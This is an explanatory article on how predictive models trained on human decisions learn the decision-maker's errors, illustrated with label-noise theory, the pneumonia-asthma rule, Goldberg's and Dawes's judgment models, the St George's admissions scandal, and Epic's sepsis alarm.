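# When models trained on human decisions learn the decision-maker instead of the facts

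## What a model learns when its labels are human decisions

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model. A developer collects past examples, each an input paired with its answer, and fits a program that predicts answers for new inputs. Often the only answers on record are decisions that people made in their work. For example, when a moderator at a social media company judges that a post broke the rule against harassment, the company stores the text of the post with the label "remove".

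The company wants to know whether the post was harassment. That fact is the target, which is what the model's users want to know about the world. The word "remove" is the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The moderator is the decider, the person or group whose judgment the label records. The label matches the target when the moderator is right but not when the moderator has, say, misread a joke between friends, and the file looks the same in both cases. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a framework for decision-support tools around this gap between label and target. They point out that nobody directly observes targets such as the "toxicity" of a comment or a patient's risk of heart disease, so developers use whatever stand-in the database offers. For the arithmetic below, suppose there is a fact about whether each post breaks the rule,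 even if nobody has written it down.

### What training rewards

A model of this sort usually gives a number between 0 and 1, and a loss function, a formula that penalises wrong answers, determines which numbers count as good. Take a large batch of posts that look alike to the model, and let q be the share that moderators removed. If the model gives the number p to all of them, squared-error loss charges (1 − p)² for each post that moderators removed and p² for each post that they kept. The average charge is

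q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can't change the last term, so the average loss is lowest when p = q. The other common choice, log loss, is −log p for a post that moderators removed and −log(1 − p) for one that they kept, and its average is also lowest at p = q. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the general result for squared error, that the best prediction for an input is the average answer for that input. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) gives proofs for both losses, with any number of possible answers.

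With enough data and enough flexibility, then, a model ends up at P(decision | input), the probability that the decider would act this way on this case. Whether the post broke the rule appears nowhere in the calculation. It comes back in only through the decider:

P(decision | input) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(decision | y, input) × P(y | input)

Here y ranges over the possible truths, which for a moderated post are "breaks the rule" and "does not break the rule". Users want the factor P(y | input). The factor P(decision | y, input) describes the decider, in this case how often moderators remove a post of this kind when it breaks the rule and how often they remove one when it doesn't. Training fits only the sum, so it doesn't reward the model for getting the individual factors right.

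### Random and systematic error

How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes the decision-makers make. Suppose moderators misjudge a random 20% of posts, whether or not the posts break the rule, because they are tired or click the wrong button. Among posts of a kind where 90% break the rule, they flag 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Where only 10% break the rule, they flag 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. A model that learns these rates and flags everything above 50% will flag every post of the first kind and none of the second. It will be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the moderators. The model does better than the people it copies because their mistakes are random error, which can't be predicted from the case and averages out over thousands of posts.

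The model's percentages are still wrong. On the posts where 90% break the rule, a model that gave the true figure would have an average squared error of 0.218, against 0.192 for a model that gives 74%, so training pushes the model away from the truth even here. This distortion doesn't matter to someone who needs only a yes or a no, and anyone who knows the 20% error rate can correct it, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

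Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* how far this tolerance extends. For yes-or-no labels, the best classifier is guaranteed to stay the same, whatever the underlying facts, only if the error rate is the same for both kinds of case and below 50%. The rate may vary with the input. Moderators could be wrong on 40% of long posts and 5% of short ones without changing the best classifier, as long as, among posts of the same length, they were wrong equally often about those that broke the rules and those that didn't. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the limit rises to 90% wrong labels. In their simulations, accuracy held up until close to the limit and then collapsed.

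In a different example, moderators misread a slang word and wrongly flag 60% of the innocent posts that contain it, but make no other errors. If 10% of the posts with the word break the rule, moderators flag all of those and 60% of the rest, for a total of 64% (10% + 54%). A model trained on their decisions learns that posts with the word are flagged 64% of the time, so it flags all of them and is right about 10%. The moderators were right about 46%, made up of the 10% that broke the rule and the 36% they correctly left alone. More data would not help, because moderators do flag 64% of these posts.

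This is systematic error, a mistake that follows from features of the case, so a model can learn to repeat it. In this example the model makes the mistake more often than the moderators did. They let some innocent posts through, but the model flags every one because its estimate is above the 50% cut-off. Had moderators wrongly flagged only 40% of the innocent posts, the overall flag rate would have been 46%, below the cut-off. The model would then have flagged none of the posts and been right about 90% of them, although its estimate of 46% would still have been far above the true 10%.

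Zhu and colleagues measure the difference with a ratio called relative signal strength. For yes-or-no labels, it is the distance of the labelled rate from one half, divided by the distance of the true rate from one half, with negative values counted as zero. For the tired moderators, the ratio is (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. By the paper's bounds, a learner then needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. For the slang word, it is (0.64 − 0.5) / (0.1 − 0.5), which is negative, so the signal is zero and no number of examples is enough. If weak-signal cases may make up a share ε of the total, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best achievable. Given enough data, training on the labels as though they were clean comes within a factor of two of that limit, so a more sophisticated algorithm has little to gain.

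The same paper has some encouraging evidence from image labelling about how often people's mistakes are of the damaging sort. In the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, about 40% are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that these errors had changed the best answer for no more than about 4% of the images, and a simple classifier they fitted to those labels was right on 95.7% of test images. That classifier relied on visual features from a network that had learned without labels. When they trained a large network from scratch on noisy labels, it overfitted and its accuracy fell. The 4% estimate also required comparison with a second, clean set of labels, which most companies do not have. And naming the animal in a photograph probably leaves less room for a shared misconception than judging slang does.

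### Why the records alone cannot separate truth from error

In the company's file, moderators flagged 64% of the posts with the slang word. This could happen if 10% of those posts broke the rule and moderators had a 60% chance of flagging each innocent post, or if 64% broke the rule and moderators made no mistakes. The formula gives 64% in both cases, so every statistic a developer can compute from the file will be the same, including a model's accuracy on records held back for testing.

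*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-class example in which the same labels, split 25%, 45% and 30%, fit a true split of about 18%, 59% and 23% under one pattern of error and about 13%, 70% and 17% under another. This ambiguity is worse when error rates vary from case to case. A few constants can describe error rates that depend only on the true class, but when the rates depend on the case, each constant becomes a function of the whole input (*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, 2020). Nobody can recover those functions from the data without an added constraint, and *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) bases its proposal on this point.

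The information has to come from outside the file, most directly from an audit. People who know the slang re-examine a hundred of the posts, with enough time and context to judge them, and find either about 10 violations or about 64.

Extra labels can also help if they are independent given the truth. Under that condition, Nguyen and colleagues show that a problem with C classes becomes solvable only with at least 2C − 1 labels per case, which is three for a yes-or-no question. Suppose three moderators judge every post with the slang word. If each has a separate 60% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent post, they will disagree on about 65% of the posts, whereas faultless moderators would never disagree. But if 60% of the innocent posts use the word in a way that every moderator misreads, all three will make the same mistakes and agree on every post, and the data will again look like the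 work of faultless moderators. To avoid paying for extra labels, Nguyen and colleagues generate them from the most similar cases in the data. With a slang word, that would probably reproduce the error, because the most similar posts contain the word too.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks for when nobody can observe the target. If a database holds more than one plausible stand-in for the target, developers can train on one and test against the others. For posts, the others might be successful appeals or complaints from the person addressed. Developers can also use sensitivity analysis to work out how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose moderators flag 64% of the posts and never miss a violation. If they wrongly flag more than 28% of the innocent posts, then most of the posts are innocent, and developers can consider whether an error rate that high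 is believable. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova's work on child-welfare screening, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and list the worries that remain. A model that perfectly predicted the moderators' verdicts on the slang posts would be right about the posts themselves 46% of the time.

### Four ways a decision enters the data

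A human decision can enter training data as the label, as an input, as a filter on which outcomes get recorded, or as an action that changes the outcome. A moderator's verdict is a label. A doctor's order for a blood test is an input that reflects the doctor's suspicion, whatever the result. A judge's bail decision is a filter, because a court can learn how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge grants release. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Medical treatment is an action that affects whether the patient lives.

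Guerdan and colleagues draw their main dividing line at this last point. A moderator's verdict has no effect on whether the post broke the rule, so the main worry is a faulty label. Where the decision does affect the outcome, the label can be perfectly accurate and the model can still mislead. What it learns is again a sum, this time over the actions a that the decider might have taken:

P(outcome | input) = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(outcome | a, input) × P(a | input)

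Someone choosing an action a needs P(outcome | a, input), the probability of the outcome if they take that action. The model instead gives an average of these probabilities across actions, weighted by how often past deciders chose each one. If the deciders also acted on something not recorded in the data, such as how ill a patient looked, then even comparing similar cases that were treated differently can mislead.

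### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a collaboration of doctors and computer scientists, wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The models were built on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. The records covered 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The models did well by the study's own measure. Among the 30% or so of patients that each model ranked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

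One of the methods learned if-then rules. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later described one of these rules in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, and Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk to how hospitals responded. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. So the records held P(death | asthma, intensive care), while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(death | asthma, at home). A tool that used the intensive-care figure for that decision could have sent home patients who badly needed a hospital bed.

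The explanation rests on clinical judgment. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when he took the rule to the doctors at a project meeting, they said it was "probably" a true pattern. He adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner, in which case some of the benefit came from the patients' decisions rather than the hospitals'. Cooper and colleagues do not report the asthma rule, but they state the assumption it violates, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who worked on the rule learner, had already warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that a model built only on hospital patients learns to predict death in hospital.

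Standard testing would not have caught the problem. A common score for such models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues measured 0.843 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the findings, and 0.857 for their own method. But the test patients with asthma came from the same hospitals as those in the training data and had presumably received the same intensive care, so rating them as low-risk improves the score. Correcting the asthma error should therefore lower the test score slightly, even though the corrected model should be better for deciding whom to admit.

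The project's neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one of its datasets, but the group still judged it too risky for real patients. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. Nobody could tell what else the network had learned. The worry looks reasonable in hindsight, because when Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with a model whose parts can be inspected one by one, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, though they had not confirmed it.

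Caruana and colleagues list deleting the asthma column as one option, but in a 2017 account Caruana rejects it and recommends keeping such variables in a model that experts can read and edit. The 2017 advice seems better, since related findings such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern after the column was deleted. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would produce the cleanest data, but Cooper and colleagues rule this out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggest instead randomising which clinicians receive the model's advice and comparing how their patients fare.

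The unrepaired model would have been the right one for a different user. Caruana gives the example of an insurer setting prices and reserves, which needs to predict how many patients will die under the care they will actually receive. Under that care, a history of asthma is associated with a lower risk of death.

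## Early statistical copies of expert judges

The pneumonia records showed which patients died. In the 1960s, psychologists were working on a harder problem, in which the only record is an expert's opinion and not the outcome. One proposal was to fit a simple formula to the expert's past judgments and then use it in place of the expert. The formula usually predicts the truth slightly better than the expert does. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the resampling technique that statisticians call bootstrapping.

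### Goldberg's clinical psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the method on a task with known answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the test results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores, and each had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Slightly under half were psychotic. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists use only the profile to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

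For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The regression gave each score a weight, and the model's rating for a patient was the weighted sum of that patient's scores. Goldberg then measured how well the psychologists' and models' ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. The gain was small but consistent. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they copied, and none of the other four did much worse.

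Testing those models on the same patients they were fitted to gave them an advantage, so Goldberg also fitted them to some of the patients and tested them on the rest. With only 86 patients to learn from, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The results varied between hospitals. In one sample of 181 patients, the average psychologist scored 0.20 and the average model 0.13, while in another sample of 200, all 29 models did better than the psychologists.

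### The lens model

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". A bored, tired or ill clinician may rate the same profile differently on Monday and Friday. These errors are random, like those of the tired moderators, so a regression on the scores mostly leaves them out.

The lens model shows how much this is worth. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person who can't observe a fact directly and has to judge it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In Goldberg's study the cues are the 11 scores. One weighted sum of the cues comes closest to the truth, and another comes closest to what the judge says. The lens model equation, in a form that Tucker published in 1964, links the judge's accuracy to how these two sums compare:

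r = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues. No weighted sum can do better than this.
- R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judge's actual judgments and the weighted sum fitted to them. It would be 1 for a judge who applied fixed weights without ever wavering.
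- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 when the judge's weights are right and falls as they go wrong.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

Replacing the judge with the fitted sum sets R<sub>s</sub> to 1, so the second half of the equation becomes zero and the copy's accuracy is G × R<sub>e</sub>.

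For the average psychologist in Goldberg's study, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> 0.77 and C 0.08. The first half of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second half is about 0.05. Their sum, 0.29, differs slightly from the 0.28 that Goldberg observed because the inputs are rounded averages. The figure for the copy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The copy gains about 0.07 from perfect consistency but loses almost 0.05 because it lacks the psychologists' skill at judging combinations.

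G is still 0.68 for the copy, because it has the psychologist's weights. With the right weights, accuracy would have been 0.46. Copying the psychologists therefore improves accuracy by 0.03 out of a possible 0.18. The remaining 0.15 is systematic error, which nobody can remove without looking at the diagnoses. Goldberg's earlier formula for the same problem, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44.

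Goldberg knew of this limit and quoted a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote about using tests in personnel decisions. They pointed out that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of those judges will also weigh it wrongly.

The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and a model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, raising R<sub>s</sub> from 0.77 to 0.89, so modelling could add little. But G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had made different mistakes about the scores, averaging should have brought G much closer to 1. Most of the error in their weights therefore seems to have been shared.

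### How large the gain usually is

Later reviews found gains of a similar size or somewhat larger. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathered lens model statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and models of the judges averaged 0.64. The 0.64 is the product of G and R<sub>e</sub>, not the result of testing the models on new cases. About four-fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, where people often judged made-up cases from two or three cues. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

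*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) used tasks closer to real decisions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 52 tasks the average gain was 0.07, and the model did better than the judges in 42. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, the same as in Goldberg's study. Kaufmann and Wittmann don't consider the difference between experts and novices firmly established, but it fits the lens model. Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts apply their own rules more consistently than novices after accounting for task difficulty, which leaves less inconsistency for a model to remove.

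### How much of the judge the model needs

Dawes later found evidence against an explanation he had once favoured for these results, that the model extracts an expert's wisdom and discards the noise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) includes a study of graduate admissions that Dawes had first published in 1971. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had admitted 111 students between 1964 and 1967, and in 1969 the faculty rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, and a linear model of the committee correlated 0.25. A regression fitted to the faculty's ratings, using only a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, correlated 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to.

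The correlation of 0.19 for the committee is imprecise. The committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, and a correlation from 23 people has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. The department also had no later ratings for the applicants it rejected, which is the problem of selective labels again. If the committee was good at spotting hopeless applicants, the correlation would not reflect that skill.

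The other part of the argument doesn't depend on that number. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built models for five sets of data. They put all the cues on a common scale and made each one count in the right direction, so that better grades always helped, but they chose the size of each weight at random. They made ten thousand such models for each task, plus one with equal weights. The table gives the average correlations with the truth.

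| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
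| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

In the two grade tasks, graduate students predicted the grades of 90 psychology students at Illinois from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. In the ellipse task, people learned from feedback to estimate a value that the experimenters had calculated from each ellipse's size, shape and shade. The formula multiplied these properties in pairs, but a simple sum of the properties with equal weights correlated 0.97 with the formula's values.

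Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, in every task except the ellipses. Equal weights did better than the models of the judges in all five tasks. For Goldberg's data, dividing each correlation by R<sub>e</sub> gives a G of about 0.65 for random weights, 0.68 for the psychologists' own weights and 0.74 for equal weights. The psychologists' ideas about which scores deserved more weight added almost nothing to accuracy.

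This works because a weighted sum is not very sensitive to its weights. Suppose two judges use the same two unrelated cues, X and Y. One counts Y double and the other counts X double, so they disagree by a factor of four about the cues' relative importance, but their totals still correlate 0.80. When cues overlap, as school grades and test scores do, the totals usually correlate even more strongly. A regression on real outcomes can find better weights, but only with enough cases. Dawes suggests 15 or 20 for each cue. Goldberg had 78 patients per score, and the regression clearly beat equal weights. The studies of grades had only nine students per measure, and the regression did slightly worse than equal weights.

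So the model needs little from the expert beyond which cues to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, though that is still real knowledge. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded a set of features for each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the right features but combined them badly, and a model that reproduced their way of combining them more consistently was no improvement. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the effect of this modeling, known as bootstrapping, as −0.01 in this study.

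Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios and found that 72% of the models then beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

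A copy therefore improves on the judge mostly by being consistent, which may also help explain why some chess models outplay the people whose games they learned from. But random weights did well only because Dawes and Corrigan had made sure that each cue's weight had the right sign. A judge may also give weight to an irrelevant cue, and a faithful copy will do the same.

### The admissions program at St George's

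St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to choose whom to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the aim was to save work and, if possible, remove inconsistencies in how staff treated applications. Franglen studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

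The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that it sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". The program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by accident. As Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, in November 1986 he walked past an office where William Evans, an administrator, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, low enough for an interview. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Collier wrote this account more than thirty years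 later, but the difference of 18 points matches the sum of the program's penalties of 15 and three points.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. After an inquiry, the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The commission chose not to serve the school with a formal notice, and St George's offered places to three people it had turned down.

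The school had earlier chances to notice. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and found nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen assured a committee that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The school apparently took the rules' origin as a reason for confidence, when it should have investigated that first.

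*A Blot on the Profession* describes the program as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". That is probably right about where the bias came from, but a copy can repeat a mistake more often than the people it learned from. Under the panel, an applicant with a foreign name might have reached a selector who didn't care about names. The editorial doesn't give figures for how many people the panel rejected for the same reasons before 1982, so readers can't tell from it whether the number rose or fell.

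### Why agreement with the panel was the wrong test

The 90–95% correlation with the panel plays the role of R<sub>s</sub> in the lens model equation. A developer can calculate it without knowing anything about who would make a good doctor. G depends on whether the panel's weights were any good, and calculating it requires outcomes. In Goldberg's study, how closely a model matched its psychologist was unrelated to how accurate that psychologist was. Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of 0.42 between R<sub>s</sub> and G across their 259 tasks, so a judge whom a formula can predict well is somewhat more likely to have sensible weights overall, but this doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular weight, such as the one on a surname, should be there.

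One bad weight also changes a correlation very little, for the same reason that equal weights work so well. Suppose a panel grades on merit, except that it marks down one applicant in eight by one standard deviation because of their name. This would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to the 16th. Suppose also that a program copies the panel's view of merit perfectly but ignores names. If names have nothing to do with merit, the program's correlation with the panel would be 1/√(1 + 0.125 × 0.875), or 0.95. A program that also copied the penalty would have a correlation of 1.00. A developer who kept adjusting the program to match the panel would therefore add the penalty, and removing it would look like a loss of accuracy, much as correcting the asthma error would have lowered the pneumonia model's test score.

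The number of minority students at the school was no better as a check. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most of its neighbours. *A Blot on the Profession* points out that such a percentage means little unless the share among applicants is also known. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form so that schools could make the comparison.

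Collier changed two entries on one application and checked how the score changed, which required no outcome data or statistics. This test would be hard to run on a human panel, whose members might remember the application or guess the test's purpose, but anyone with access to the program could have run it in 1979.

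## Hospital records: test orders and the Epic sepsis alarm

The St George's program learned from the selectors' gradings, so the human decisions were its labels. In models trained on hospital records, human decisions are also among the inputs. An electronic health record holds a patient's test results, prescriptions, vital signs and diagnoses, and most of these exist only because somebody decided to measure something or write it down. A blood count appears only if a clinician orders one. The order depends on what the clinician saw and suspected at the bedside, much of which is recorded in no other way. A model can therefore predict illness well by using the order as a sign of the clinician's suspicion. This becomes a problem when the hospital sends the prediction as a warning to the same clinician, who already had that suspicion.

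### What the timing of a blood test reveals

In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006 to measure how much information the orders carry. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well two predictors indicated whether a patient would still be alive three years later. The first was the test result, including any flag marking it as high or low. The second was the timing, meaning the hour and weekday of the test and, if the patient had taken the same test before, the hours since the previous one. Every model also included the patient's age, sex and race.

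A white blood cell count outside the normal range can point to an infection, leukaemia or failing bone marrow. In the study, about 94% of patients with a normal count were alive three years later, against 87% of those with a low count and 88% of those with a high one. But the hour of the test made as much difference. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the rate for patients tested at 4 pm with a low count (93.0%) or a high one (91.4%).

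The hour of a test is associated with survival because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at 4 am usually means that somebody was already worried. Many of these patients were staying in the hospital, which explained some of the difference in survival but not all of it. The time between tests was even more strongly associated with survival. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous count, 78.9% of patients survived. When at least a year had passed, more than 95% survived even if the new count was abnormal.

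Agniel and colleagues could model pairs of consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 types of test. For 174 of these, the timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and the timing predicted better than the result for 118 of those 174. Much of this advantage came from the time between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which removed that information, the best single predictor was the result or its flag for 126 types of test and the hour or weekday for 118.

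For 233 of the 272 types of test, simply having had the test was also associated with the patient's chance of survival, whatever the result. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower one, including cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of test orders carries useful information, though analysts often remove it from the data as noise. Methods for handling noise usually assume that it is random, whereas doctors order tests for reasons. An order at 4 am reflects "the physician's experience, intuition, and assessment", most of which the record doesn't otherwise contain. Timing can also make up for missing data. Insurance claims often list tests without their results, but a researcher could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that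 doctors soon repeated.

The study used deliberately simple models, each with one type of test and no information about diagnoses or drugs, so it doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than test results in a full model of a patient. Some blood measurements also rise and fall naturally over the day, which could explain part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Timing helps to predict death but can't be used to prevent it, since, as Agniel and colleagues point out, a doctor would not delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival.

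### A benchmark built from hospital bills

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform with almost nothing except these decisions. They call data "clinician-initiated" if it exists because of a clinician's specific choice or insight, such as a prescription, a referral or a test that isn't routine for that kind of patient. The test's result doesn't count, because it measures the patient's body.

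Hospital bills record which tests and treatments patients received, but not the test results. A bill for the day of admission might list a chest X-ray, two tests for heart damage and a dose of heparin. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on the bills from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, along with patients' demographic details and the information available when they arrived. They compared these networks with published models trained on full medical records from two hospitals, which included notes, vital signs and test results.

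| Outcome | AUROC from first-day bills | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The bills supplied an average of 120 pieces of information per patient and the full records about 217,000, according to *Behind the paper*, a blog post on the study. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore suspect that models built on full records also get much of their accuracy from "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians. They propose the billing scores as a benchmark. Anyone who says a model can guide decisions about individual patients should first show that it does better than a model given only what clinicians have already done.

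They give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that learned to associate the order with the condition still rates the patient as high-risk. If the doctor orders more tests to find the reason for the rating, the model may count those orders as further evidence of danger. The extra orders also make the new data differ from the model's training data.

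The comparison between bills and full records is rougher than the table suggests. For deaths in hospital, the billing model ranks 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order and the full-record model 5%, so "close" overstates how similar they are. On the other hand, the bills covered only the calendar day of admission, so for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, the billing model had half an hour of activity to work with, while the other models had 24 hours. The two sets of models were also tested on different patients. Finally, demographic details and information about the provider already captured most of the signal, so some of the billing model's accuracy did not come from clinicians' suspicions.

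Passing the benchmark wouldn't prove that a model is useful, either. A developer could beat 0.89 by adding doctors' notes, which would give the model a fuller account of what the doctors suspected. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to show that any improvement comes from other data, such as raw scans or continuous monitoring. A model that scored below 0.89 could still be valuable if its warning came before anyone had acted.

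They think the billing type of model could serve as a second opinion on the clinician. A model trained on lung scans might rate a patient as high-risk for a blood clot, while a model trained on clinicians' actions rates the same patient as low-risk because the doctor has done nothing about a clot. Either the scan model or the doctor has probably missed something, so the disagreement is a reason to look again.

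### How Epic's model defined sepsis

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals have good reason to want an automatic warning. The most widely used one comes from Epic Systems, whose record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model uses about 50 variables, including vital signs, test results and medication orders.

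To train such a model, a developer needs to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher there, says that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

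So clinicians' decisions supplied the label as well as some of the inputs. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably never have been billed for it and would have entered the data as a healthy comparison. Among the recognised cases, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh points out that clinicians do miss sepsis, and a warning would help most in those cases.

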